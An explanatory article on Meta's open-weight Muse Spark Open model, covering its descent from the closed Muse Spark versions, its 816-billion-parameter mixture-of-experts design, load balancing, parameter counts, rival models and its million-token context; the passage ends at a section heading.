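# Muse Spark Open: Meta's 816-billion-parameter open-weight model for coding and agents

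## What Muse Spark Open is and how it descends from the closed Muse Spark

Muse Spark Open is a large language model whose weights Meta published on 15 October 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion for any one token, and can process up to a million tokens at once. It accepts images and sound as well as text. Meta trained it mainly for programming and for agent work, in which a model repeatedly acts through software tools and uses each result to decide what to do next. Anybody can download and run the weights, though the licence limits some commercial uses.

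The name "Muse Spark Open" is a little misleading because it suggests that the original Muse Spark is now free to download. Meta launched that model in April 2026 and has kept it closed. It has since launched several numbered versions under the same name.

### Parameters, checkpoints and open weights

A language model takes in and produces tokens, which are pieces of words, images or sounds. A million tokens of English text is about 750,000 words.

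Inside the model, every token becomes a long list of numbers, and most of the computation is multiplying that list by tables of other numbers. If x is the list and W is a table with m rows and n columns, one such step computes y = Wx, and the table adds m × n numbers to the model. A 10,000 by 10,000 table adds 100 million. The numbers in these tables are the model's parameters, and their values come from training rather than from engineers. Training starts with random values, has the model predict the next token of some text, measures the error, and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats the prediction and adjustment an enormous number of times, and the final values hold whatever the model has learned.

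When people talk about "open weights", they almost always mean all of a model's parameters. Strictly speaking, a weight is a parameter that multiplies something, and other parameters do different jobs, such as adding a constant.

Muse Spark Open uses only about 5 percent of its parameters on any one token, because its layers contain many alternative sub-networks and send each token through a few of them. The other 95 percent still take up space. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, each parameter takes 2 bytes, so all 816 billion take about 1.6 terabytes, of which the 42 billion active parameters account for 84 gigabytes. BF16 uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (which sets how large or small the number is) and seven for the digits. It covers the same range as the 32-bit format it shortens, but less precisely, and the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.008. Neural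 networks tolerate this well because they depend very little on the exact value of any single parameter.

Meta trains its models in two broad phases, pretraining and post-training, and the difference between them is needed to understand how the open model relates to the closed ones. In pretraining, the model learns to predict tokens and, according to *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta's research post on the April model, acquires its core understanding, reasoning and coding ability. The result is called the base model. It can continue a text plausibly, but it does not reliably follow instructions, call tools or refuse requests. Post-training is everything the developers do afterwards to make it do these things reliably.

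Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The April post shows how much this can change a model after pretraining has finished. Meta rewarded correct answers and penalized long thinking. On some tests, including the mathematics contest AIME, the model first improved by reasoning at greater length. The penalty then led it to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, after which its reasoning grew longer again and its results improved further. Meta also reported steady gains on the training tasks, both in the share the model solved in a single attempt and in the share it solved at least once in sixteen attempts. The second gain suggests that training did not merely narrow the model to a few reliable methods.

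Post-training changes the values of the parameters. As a rule it leaves their number and arrangement alone.

A checkpoint is a copy of all of a model's parameters, saved at one point in training. A training run produces many checkpoints, and the model a company ships is the one it chose to release. Two checkpoints can behave differently even when little training separates them, so it matters which one a tester had. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested what Meta calls a "near-launch checkpoint" of the April model. Its results therefore apply to a model very close to the released one, but perhaps not identical to it.

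An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters other people can download and run, even if its licence attaches conditions, as the one for Muse Spark Open does. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, describes such a model as one that anyone can download for free, run on their own equipment, and modify as they wish. That fits Meta's older models well enough, but it is too strict as a general definition. "Open source" is a stronger claim. In software it means that the licence does not restrict who may use the code or for what purpose, and many people would add that an open source model must come with an account of its training data. Meta tends to use the two terms interchangeably.

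With a closed model, the customer sends text to the company's servers and gets text back, usually through an API (an interface that lets one program call another). The customer never receives the model's weights, and the company can change, restrict or withdraw the model at any time. The company can't do this to weights that people have already downloaded.

### From Llama to Muse Wonder

Before 2026 Meta was the best-known American company to give away the weights of its language models, the Llama family. The last of them, Llama 4, came out in April 2025. Kahn recalls that critics widely panned it, and that Meta later admitted to having used specialised, unreleased versions to raise some of the published benchmark scores. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 percent non-voting stake in Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang as chief AI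 officer. Wang led a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which rebuilt Meta's training methods from scratch over the next nine months.

Meta released the first result, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. Its newsroom announcement, also titled *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), calls the model "small and fast by design" and presents it as the first of a series in which Meta uses each generation to test its methods before building a larger one. The public could use Muse Spark in the Meta AI app and on the company's website, and selected partners got a private preview of an API. Kahn pointed out that this made Muse Spark even more closed than the models of Meta's rivals, which any customer can buy access to.

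Meta disclosed little about Muse Spark. It said that its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with less than a tenth of the computation. DeepLearning.AI's article *Life After Llama* lists the parameter count, architecture and training data among the undisclosed details. Meta did say that the model lagged in long agent tasks and coding. On an index of coding benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Muse Spark scored 47, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 57, as *Life After Llama* reports. Meta now recommends Muse Spark Open for both coding and agent tasks, so there must have been a good deal of training between the two models.

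Many developers had built projects on Llama and were unhappy that Muse Spark was closed. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described the model as a clean break from the Llama line. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote on the same day that the Muse family would include new open source models. Meta said in its newsroom announcement that it hoped to open "future versions" of Muse Spark, but it made no promise to open the model it had just launched.

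Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July, along with the Meta Model API, which let outside developers pay to use the model. The API opened as a public preview for developers in the United States, who could sign up without going through a sales department. Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, reports that Zuckerberg promised "aggressive pricing" and that the new version still trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models on one coding leaderboard.

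Less than a month later, on 5 August, Meta released Muse Spark 1.2, the version most relevant here, together with its own coding agent, Muse Code. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, quotes Meta's description of the model as a coding-focused update to 1.1, trained with much more computation on coding tasks and in a wider range of environments. Meta trained the model and Muse Code to work together. It charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, or $0.10 and $0.20 if the customer let Meta use the data to improve its products.

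Five days after that, Meta returned to open weights with a much smaller model. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main site for sharing models, announced Muse Glimmer on 10 August. Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and is available under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. In BF16 it takes up 60 gigabytes, which fits on a single large graphics processor. Meta made Glimmer by distilling Muse Spark, which means training the smaller model on the larger one's outputs. Glimmer learned to imitate Muse Spark but contains none of its parameters.

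Around the same time, Wang said that Muse Spark 1.2 would also get an open-weight version, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*. Constellation Research attributes Meta's change of course to the market. By its account, the cost of running AI models had surged, businesses wanted more control over the models they depend on, and Meta, which makes its money from advertising, can afford to give away what Anthropic and OpenAI need to sell. Zuckerberg gave other reasons in an essay that accompanied the Glimmer release, arguing that the United States and its allies should lead in open models and that a balance of power is the foundation of safety.

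Meta had released two newer models by the time the open version of 1.2 appeared. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2 September 2026) describes a model that handles long jobs and complicated instructions better, asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous, and checks with the user before taking consequential actions. Meta trained it across many harnesses (a harness is the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions), whereas it had fitted 1.2 closely to Muse Code. The price stayed the same. In an interview for Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), Wang called the model "very competitive" with the leading ones and said Meta was developing more powerful models.

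Two of these, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, arrived on 12 October. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduces them as the company's most capable models. Both are closed. Customers can use Muse Wonder through the API and Muse Code, and Wonder Full through a Muse Code subscription. On 15 October, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open.

### Which Muse Spark the open weights are

In its main announcement of 15 October, Meta refers only to "the open-weight version of Muse Spark", without specifying which version of Muse Spark the open model is based on. News reports that follow this wording are easy to misread. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, begins by saying that Meta had released open weights for a model that had been proprietary since April, which on its own would suggest that the April model is now available. A few paragraphs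 later, Riley identifies the starting point as Muse Spark 1.2.

The clearest statement comes from the Meta engineers who work on PyTorch, a widely used software framework for building neural networks. The title of their post, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), identifies the version outright. The text adds two qualifications. Muse Spark Open builds on the August release but has had additional safety post-training, and it has the same base model as Muse Spark 1.3. (Meta's own announcement offers a small piece of corroboration: the file name of its title picture contains the words "muse-spark-1-2-open-weights".)

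Muse Spark Open shares a pretrained base model with the closed Muse Spark 1.2 and 1.3. Meta post-trained that base to produce Muse Spark 1.2, which went on sale in August, and then gave 1.2 further safety training, including training to refuse requests, to produce Muse Spark Open. Muse Spark 1.3, Meta's September model, had different post-training, which Muse Spark Open did not receive.

In April Meta described three layers of protection for Muse Spark: it filtered the pretraining data, trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and ran guardrails around the model as part of the service. The guardrails stay on Meta's servers when someone downloads the weights. Meta therefore gave Muse Spark Open the additional training, which the PyTorch team says should make the model more robust against misuse when it runs without them.

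Muse Spark Open and the Muse Spark 1.2 that Meta sells are different checkpoints. They probably behave alike on most tasks, but safety training can change a model's behaviour on tasks it wasn't meant to affect. A benchmark score for one is therefore good evidence about the other, but not a measurement of it. Similarly, a prompt tested on the paid service may produce different results on a downloaded copy.

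Meta had not announced the size of the closed Muse Spark 1.2 and 1.3. Since they belong to the same family as Muse Spark Open, and post-training ordinarily leaves the number of parameters unchanged, they presumably also have 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active. This inference is fairly safe, but it would be wrong if Meta altered the architecture after pretraining or serves paying customers a smaller variant.

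No similar inference can be drawn about the April model. The table below compares that model with 1.2 and the open model. Where Meta's posts don't give context length or inputs, the table relies on *Life After Llama* and on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to many companies' models. An empty cell means Meta has published no figure.

| | Muse Spark, 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2, 5 August 2026 | Muse Spark Open, 15 October 2026 |
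|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Meta's app and website; private API preview for selected partners | Paid API and Muse Code | Weights to download; API access through other companies |
| Context length | 262,000 tokens, according to *Life After Llama* | 1 million tokens, according to OpenRouter | 1 million tokens |
| Inputs | Text, images and speech, according to *Life After Llama* | Text, images, video and PDF documents, according to OpenRouter | Text, images, audio and video |
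| Total parameters | | | 816 billion |
| Active parameters | | | 42 billion |
| What else Meta disclosed | Training methods in outline, benchmark results, a safety report | The focus of the training, API prices | The weights themselves, a model card, a model definition for further training |

The empty cells in the April column can't be reliably filled in from the model's name or Meta's description of it. The shared name Muse Spark is weak evidence that all the versions are the same size, because a company can keep a product name while changing the underlying model. Meta called the April model small in its newsroom announcement, but this is also weak evidence that it had fewer than 816 billion parameters and that the later versions rest on a new, bigger base. "Small" may have meant small compared with the models Meta was planning, or it may have referred to the active parameters, which govern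 speed. A model with 42 billion active parameters could pass for small and fast in 2026.

The increase in context length does not settle the question either, because developers often extend a model's context by training it further on long documents, without changing its size. OpenRouter's entry for 1.2 does not list audio, which Muse Spark Open accepts. This does not necessarily mean that the two networks differ, because a service can accept fewer kinds of input than its underlying model can process.

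Muse Spark 1.1's place in the lineage is also uncertain. Meta called 1.2 an update to 1.1, which suggests, but doesn't establish, that the two share a base. The lineage is firmly established only from 1.2 onwards.

Meta ranks Muse Spark Open below Muse Wonder. On 12 October it called the two Wonder models its most capable, and three days later it claimed only that Muse Spark Open ranked first among American open-weight models. The Wonder announcement gives some indication of why they differ. Meta compared Muse Spark 1.3 with Muse Wonder Full on two groups of tasks, one representing what it had targeted in post-training and the other what it had not, and let both models think for varying lengths of time. With more thinking, the two models improved at a similar rate on the untargeted tasks. But at any given score on the targeted tasks, Wonder Full did better on the untargeted ones than the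 trend for 1.3 would predict. Meta attributes this to the Wonder models' larger and stronger base models, which it says help the gains from post-training carry over to new problems.

This matters for the open model because it has the base that did worse in the comparison. If Meta is right, outside developers can improve Muse Spark Open on the tasks they choose through further post-training, but the gains will carry over to other tasks less well than they would with the same post-training on Wonder's base. The evidence is suggestive at best, because Meta picked both groups of tasks and the two models may differ in their post-training as well as their bases. The plot alone can't show which of the two produced the gap. As for size, if Meta means total parameters by "larger", both Wonder models have more than 816 billion.

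## How the mixture-of-experts design works

Muse Spark Open uses a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, in which layers contain alternative sub-networks called experts. In each layer, a small learned component called the router selects which experts process a token. Because each token uses only the selected experts, the model is cheaper to train and faster to run than an ordinary model of the same size. It still needs as much memory, because the next token may go to any expert.

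### From one feed-forward network to 256 experts

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar layers. A token travels up the stack as a list of numbers, x, and each layer changes the list in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. A feed-forward network then works on each token separately, multiplying its list by tables that make it longer, applying a simple non-linear function, and multiplying the result by another table that restores the original length. In SwiGLU, the variant that most recent models use, there are three tables:

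F(x) = C (swish(Ax) ∘ Bx)

A and B lengthen the list, C shortens it again, and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Swish is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The layer adds F(x) to x instead of replacing x, so each layer corrects what the earlier ones produced.

Most of a model's parameters are in these feed-forward tables. Muse Glimmer, the small model Meta released in August, is a convenient example because it is dense, as Raschka points out in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*. A dense model uses every parameter to compute every token. According to the specification sheet *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Glimmer has 52 layers, and its lists have a length of 6,656, which increases to 19,968 inside the feed-forward network. Three tables of 6,656 × 19,968 contain about 399 million parameters per layer, or 20.7 billion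 over all 52 layers, which is more than two thirds of the model.

An MoE model leaves attention unchanged and replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with many, each with its own parameters. Muse Spark Open has 256 of these networks per layer and uses 8 for each token, according to Hugging Face's launch post, as summarised in Owen's *What Muse Spark Open's 816B size means for developers* (2026). The layer then adds up those 8 outputs, giving some more weight than others (Vector Institute, *Mixture-of-Experts*).

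The router itself is one more table, with a row rᵢ for each expert i. For each token, the layer computes:

- a score for every expert, sᵢ = rᵢ · x, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results
- the set T of the k experts with the highest scores
- a weight for each expert in T, gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), where the sum runs over the experts in T, so that the weights add up to 1
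- the output, y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), where Eᵢ(x) is what expert i produces and the sum again runs over T

For an example small enough to work by hand, suppose there are four experts and two are chosen. The lists have only two entries, and the token is x = (2, 1).

| Expert | Router row | Score | Weight | Expert's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.27 | (4, −1) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.73 | (1, 3) |
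| 3 | (−1, 1) | −1 | not chosen | not computed |
| 4 | (0.2, −0.4) | 0 | not chosen | not computed |

Experts 2 and 1 have the highest scores. Their weights are e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73 and e¹ / (e² + e¹) = 0.27, so y = 0.73 × (1, 3) + 0.27 × (4, −1) = (1.81, 1.92). Adding this to x gives (3.81, 2.92), which goes on to the next layer. All of the saving comes from not running the other two experts. Later tokens may use them. For example, a token that arrives as (−1, 2) gets the scores −0.5, −1, 3 and −1, and goes to experts 3 and 1.

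Developers vary this scheme in several ways. A well-documented example is Marin 535B-A23B, a model of similar design from the Marin project, which develops its models in public. The name follows a common convention of giving the total parameters (535 billion) and the active parameters (23 billion). *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) explains the reasoning behind the design. Marin's router uses a sigmoid, a function that turns each expert's score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the other experts' scores. The layer then rescales the chosen experts' numbers so that they add up to 2.5. In the toy case, the weights would be 1.37 and 1.13, a much more even split than 73 to 27. Each layer also has two shared experts, which process every token regardless of which experts the router chooses.

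### Why routers collapse and how load balancing prevents it

Without some correction, a router tends to send nearly all tokens to a few experts. At the start of training, all the experts are about equally bad, and the router happens to score some of them higher. Those experts process more tokens and improve faster, so training raises their scores, which brings them still more tokens. Experts that the router doesn't choose don't improve. Their weight is zero, so changing their parameters would not change the output, and training leaves those parameters as they were.

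*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) reported this pattern in one of the first large MoE language models. In a model like Muse Spark Open, if the router used only 64 of the 256 experts in each layer, nearly 600 billion parameters would take up memory without being used.

Imbalance also slows training. Developers spread the experts over many processors, and a layer can't finish until its busiest processor does. Marin trained on 46.1 million tokens per step and used 8 of 384 experts, so the average expert received about 960,000 tokens per step. If one expert receives three times as many, the processors with lighter loads have to wait. Some training systems avoid the wait by reserving a fixed amount of space for each expert and dropping the surplus tokens, which then skip that expert. Token dropping was one of the problems Dial had to consider in designing Marin. Partway through the run,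 the project switched to a method that lets processors send each other unequal numbers of tokens.

The oldest remedy still in wide use is to add a penalty for imbalance to the error that training tries to reduce. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, in *Switch Transformers* (2021), used this one:

penalty = α N Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ the share of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ the average probability the router gives it, and α a small constant that sets the penalty's weight. With four experts and perfectly even use, every f and every P is 1/4 and the penalty is α. The penalty rises to 2α if two experts split all the tokens equally, and to 4α if one expert receives them all. Reducing this penalty can conflict with the main training aim. A large α forces the router to send tokens to experts that are worse for them, while a small α may not prevent the collapse.

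The Chinese company DeepSeek largely avoided this conflict in its V3 model of December 2024. It gave every expert an adjustable bias bᵢ and had the router pick the experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ, but computed the weights from the original scores alone. After each training step, it slightly lowered the bias of overloaded experts and raised that of underused ones. Suppose expert 1 in the toy case is overloaded and expert 4 is underused. Once their biases reach −0.6 and +0.6, their adjusted scores are 0.4 and 0.6, and the router sends the token to expert 4 instead. With a typical adjustment of 0.001 per step, the biases reach these values after 600 steps.

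Marin uses a more direct method called quantile balancing. A fair share for each of its 384 experts is 8/384 of the tokens, or about 2.1 percent. Marin uses the distribution of an expert's scores over a batch to find the cutoff that would give the expert about that share, then sets the adjustment at once instead of approaching it in small steps. Sorting millions of scores would be slow, so Marin counts how many fall into each of a series of bins and estimates the cutoff from the counts.

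### What the experts specialise in

According to Owen, each expert in Muse Spark Open learns whatever patterns training happened to direct to it, and the router chooses experts afresh for every token in every layer. Despite the name, no single expert handles a subject such as medicine or Python. Each token in a question about medicine passes through eight experts in one layer, a different eight in the next, and so on through the last layer.

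The name "expert" made more sense when researchers introduced it, because each expert was a complete network with an identifiable job. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton trained several small networks together with a gating network that decided how much each should contribute. When trained to tell vowels apart, the system divided the problem into simpler parts, and different networks took on different parts. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues put thousands of experts inside a single layer of a larger network, activated only a few for each input, and built models of up to 137 billion parameters. Their router divided up intermediate steps of a computation, and people have no names for those steps.

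*Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports which experts in Mixtral 8x7B, a model from the French company Mistral, handled text from different fields. Biology abstracts, philosophy papers and research preprints used the experts in nearly the same proportions, and only a collection of mathematics problems differed slightly. The clearer patterns had more to do with the form of the text than its subject. The word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert, as did the spaces that indent a program.

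The evidence is less clear for models with more experts. Muennighoff and colleagues, in *OLMoE* (2024), studied a model that uses 8 of the 64 experts in each layer for each token, and found that some experts handled much more scientific text or program code than an even division would give them. With 256 experts per layer, Muse Spark Open could divide the work more finely, and some of its experts may well be used much more often for code than for poetry. Those experts still couldn't be removed and run separately as a coding model, because the same code also passes through many experts that serve other text.

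Load balancing also discourages experts from specialising by subject. If one expert handled all the medical text and nothing else, it would go unused during a batch of programming data, and the balancing would push other tokens towards it.

### Where the 816 billion parameters are

The split between total and active parameters follows from two sums. Let E be the number of parameters in the experts and R the number in everything else: attention, the routers, any shared experts, and the embedding tables, which convert tokens into lists of numbers and back. If each token uses k of n experts, then

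total = E + R

active = (k/n) E + R

This calculation also works for Mixtral 8x22B, a larger model that Mistral released in 2024. Its dimensions are listed on Ollama, a service for downloading and running models. It has 56 layers with 8 experts each, and uses 2 experts per layer for each token. Its lists have 6,144 entries, which the experts lengthen to 16,384. One expert has 3 × 6,144 × 16,384 parameters, or about 302 million, so all 448 experts have 135.3 billion. Attention and the embedding tables add about 5.3 billion, for a total of 140.6 billion. The active count is a quarter of the expert parameters plus the other 5.3 billion, or 39.2 billion. Mistral advertises 141 billion parameters, with 39 billion active.

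The figures for Muse Spark Open imply about 49 billion active parameters per token, but the official number is 42 billion. Owen reports, citing Hugging Face's launch post, that the experts hold about 97 percent of the parameters, or 792 billion. Each token uses 8 of the 256 experts, or one thirty-second of those parameters, which is about 25 billion. The remaining 3 percent of the model adds about 24 billion.

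One can also solve for the experts' share from the 42 billion active parameters. Subtracting the second sum from the first gives (31/32) E = 774 billion, so E is 799 billion, or 97.9 percent of the total, which would normally be rounded to 98. Ordinary rounding doesn't explain the difference, because even at 97.5 percent, the upper limit of what rounds to 97, the active count would be 45 billion.

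Either the 97 percent is a rough figure, or the 42 billion excludes some parameters. The second explanation is plausible because developers count active parameters differently. Some omit the embedding tables, since looking up a token's list takes almost no computation. A model that accepts images and sound also has encoders that turn them into tokens, and these are not used when the input is text.

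The size of the omission can be estimated from Muse Glimmer, which has the same vocabulary and image encoder design as Muse Spark Open, according to Owen. *Muse Glimmer 30B* lists a vocabulary of 202,048 tokens and 1.5 billion "auxiliary" parameters, which are presumably mostly the image encoder. If Muse Spark Open's token vectors were as long as Glimmer's, one embedding table would have 202,048 × 6,656 parameters, or 1.34 billion. Large models usually have two such tables, one for input and one for output. Two tables and the auxiliary parameters would total about 4.2 billion parameters.

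| Assumption | Parameters in experts | Of these, used per token | Active count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 97% are in experts, and nothing is left out | 792 billion | 24.7 billion | 49 billion |
| The active count is 42 billion, and nothing is left out | 799 billion (97.9%) | 25.0 billion | 42 billion |
| The active count is 42 billion, leaving out 4.2 billion | 795 billion (97.4%) | 24.8 billion | 42 billion |

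On the last assumption, all the published figures agree after rounding. This explanation is an inference that depends on using Glimmer's dimensions and on Meta having left out the output table. A strict count would include that table because the model multiplies by it whenever it produces a token. If only the input table and the encoder are left out, the share is just above 97.5 percent, so the explanation narrowly fails unless the audio encoder makes up the difference. Anyone with the weights can settle this by adding up the sizes of the tables.

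The uncertainty has little practical effect. Under every assumption, each token uses about 25 billion expert parameters and at least 17 billion more that are shared by all tokens.

### Why a laboratory makes a model this sparse

Sparsity here means the number of experts divided by the number each token uses. It is 256/8 = 32 for Muse Spark Open, 48 for Marin, and 4 for Mixtral 8x22B.

The main reason to increase it is the amount of computation that training takes. For each token, training uses each active parameter in about two arithmetic operations to make the prediction and about four more to work out the corrections. The number of operations in pretraining is therefore roughly 6 × active parameters × tokens. Marin's earlier models fit this formula. For one with 16 billion active parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, the formula gives 0.96 × 10²³ operations, and Dial's figure is about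 10²³. For another with 2 billion active parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, both figures are 1.2 × 10²³. The formula does not use the models' total sizes, which are 129 billion and 67 billion parameters.

Training Marin 535B-A23B on 18 trillion tokens took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations by the same formula. The project had planned for this to take about 80 days on 768 Nvidia GB200 processors. A dense model with 535 billion parameters would have needed 23 times as many operations, or about five years on the same processors.

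The inactive parameters also contribute to the model's performance. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, tested this in small-scale experiments before building Kimi K2, which uses 8 of 384 experts. According to its technical report on K2 (2025), the model's error fell every time Moonshot added experts while holding the number of active parameters constant. To reach the same error, a model with a sparsity of 48 needed 1.69 times less computation than one with a sparsity of 8, 1.39 times less than one at 16, and 1.15 times less than one at 32.

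These figures also show why a laboratory might stop at 32. Going from 8 to 32 saves about a third of the computation. Going to 48 saves another 13 percent, but Muse Spark Open would need 384 experts per layer instead of 256. At their present size, the extra experts would add about 400 billion parameters, and everyone who runs the model would need memory for them. Meta hasn't said that it reasoned this way. Moonshot's figures come from its own architecture and training methods, so the exact percentages may not apply to Meta's model, though the general pattern of falling returns probably does.

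In *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), Abnar and colleagues at Apple found that sparser models make better use of a fixed amount of computation, and that the best sparsity rises with model size. But on reading comprehension, their denser models did better than sparser ones with the same pretraining error. Some tasks seem to depend on how much computation a model does per token as well as on how much it has stored.

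Developers have also moved to more and smaller experts because having more possible combinations lets the router match the computation to each token far more finely. Mixtral's router picks 2 of 8 experts in each layer, which allows 28 combinations, while a router that picks 8 of 256 has about 410 trillion.

Marin is a useful example of how developers make such a decision, because Dial gives reasons that companies usually keep private. Many of them concerned time. The project received its processors on 15 July 2026 and wanted the best model it could have by December. It allowed about 25 days for preparation and 15 as a reserve. Dial weighed how efficiently each architecture learned, how fast it would run once finished, and how much of the processors' theoretical speed it achieved during training. The last counted most, so a feature that was promising in theory was worth little if it slowed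 the processors down. Every week the team asked whether the gain from another week of tuning would outweigh the lost training time.

Dial also wanted a predictable run. Marin publishes a forecast before each large run and lets anyone watch the results live. Its two earlier MoE models had ended within 1 percent of their forecast error, without any sudden jumps. This evidence would not have applied to a very different architecture, so choosing one would have required a larger expected gain. The project also planned to use the model for research on reinforcement learning, where a familiar design makes it easier to apply what other laboratories have learned.

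The trial runs revealed unexpected faults. In about one run in ten, at about one step in 10,000, the table that produces the model's output suddenly shrank because of a numerical error in a calculation split across processors. Another fault involved the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. In a small MoE model, one way of adjusting the embedding table seemed to work well, with the largest correction about 6 times the typical one. That ratio rose to about 60 when the team raised the table's learning rate to 1.2 times the original, and to about 700 at 1.4 times. The team changed how it trained that table before starting the main run.

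Marin compresses each token's list from 6,144 to 3,072 entries before the token reaches the experts. This halves the size of each expert's tables and the amount of data that processors have to exchange, which helps explain how Marin can have 384 experts. Solving the two sums for Marin puts about 523 billion parameters in the routed experts, or 97.7 percent of the total, almost the same share as in Muse Spark Open. However, routed experts account for about 11 billion of Marin's 23 billion active parameters, slightly less than half, compared with about 60 percent in Muse Spark Open. Marin therefore does relatively more of its computation in attention, the shared experts and the other parts that every token uses.

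Marin is a better guide to the constraints it shared with Meta than to Meta's priorities. Dial distinguishes between a model meant to approach the best available, which loses value gradually if it falls short, and one meant to be users' first choice, which is worth little unless it is the best. Marin was the first kind, so avoiding failure mattered more than a small gain in quality. Meta built the base of Muse Spark Open for a paid service that had to compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's, so it may have been willing to take more risk.

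### The sizes of rival models

Muse Spark Open is not unusually large or sparse among the open-weight models of 2026. Most of the sizes in the table below come from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a reference collection of model designs last updated on 5 September. Some cells are empty because the gallery gives only the total size for some models. The table includes older models to show how the proportions have changed.

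| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Experts used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 42 billion | 5.1% | 8 of 256 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | | | |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | | | |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | | | |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion | 6 billion | 4.8% | |
| Tencent Hy4-preview | 770 billion | 49 billion | 6.4% | |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | 10% | |
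| Marin 535B-A23B | 535 billion | 23 billion | 4.3% | 8 of 384 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | about 3% | 8 of 384 |
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 8 of 256 |
| Mixtral 8x22B (2024) | 141 billion | 39 billion | 28% | 2 of 8 |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 30 billion | 100% | dense |

Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 are the Chinese models that people most often compare with Muse Spark Open. They came out on 16 July and 18 August (Lambert, 2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*). Kimi K3 has 3.4 times as many parameters as Meta's model. Raschka's gallery lists only the smaller Flash version of GLM 5.3. The full version may well have 744 billion parameters, as GLM-5, 5.1 and 5.2 all do, but a new version can also bring a new base model. Alibaba's two Qwen3.8 models in the gallery are much smaller than Muse Spark Open. One is in the table, and the other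 has 27 billion parameters.

Meta's design is closest to that of DeepSeek V3, which has the same number of experts per layer, uses the same number for each token, and activates nearly the same share of its parameters. That arrangement was almost two years old by October 2026. Meta seems to have chosen proportions that other laboratories had already shown to work, as Marin did.

The mixture-of-experts design lets Muse Spark Open have 27 times as many parameters as Glimmer, a related dense model, while using only 1.4 times as many for each token.

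### What Meta has left out about training

The release of the weights ended much of the guesswork about the architecture. In July, systems-analysis.ru's *Muse Spark (Meta AI)* still listed the parameter count, number of layers and routing among the details Meta had not published about its closed models, and described any claim that Muse Spark was an MoE model as speculative. Since the closed 1.2 and 1.3 share a base with Muse Spark Open, it is now safe to say that they are MoE models too. Whether the April model is one remains undocumented.

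The same list included the number of training tokens and a full inventory of the training data. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open omits both, along with the amount of computation used in training, the type of router, the load-balancing method, and whether the model has shared experts. Meta has to supply the exact routing rule and the dimensions of every table with the weights, because software can't run the model correctly without them. Those details would show the type of router and any shared experts, but not necessarily how Meta balanced the load during training.

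The amount of computation used in training is much harder to reconstruct. With 42 billion active parameters, every trillion tokens of pretraining takes about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. If Meta used 18 trillion tokens, as Marin did, pretraining took about 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations. If it used 40 trillion, pretraining took about 10²⁵. The model's size and architecture don't show which figure is closer, and neither figure includes post-training, for which Meta says it used much more computation in 1.2 than in 1.1. Meta's claim in April that it could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation doesn't help, because it was about an earlier model and compared training methods without giving a total.

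## The million-token context and the inputs that fill it

Muse Spark Open has a context window of a million tokens, which is the most it can take into account at once. Instructions, files, images, recordings, and the model's own reasoning and answers all count towards the limit. A long context takes a lot of memory, because the model stores about 250 kilobytes of intermediate results for every token. Models also tend to become less accurate as the context fills up.

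"A million" is a rounded figure. LLM Reference, a model catalogue, lists a context window of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) tokens for the closed Muse Spark 1.2. *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists 1.05 million tokens for the open model at four of the five companies that host it, and 1 million at the fifth, Modal.

### Attention and the KV cache

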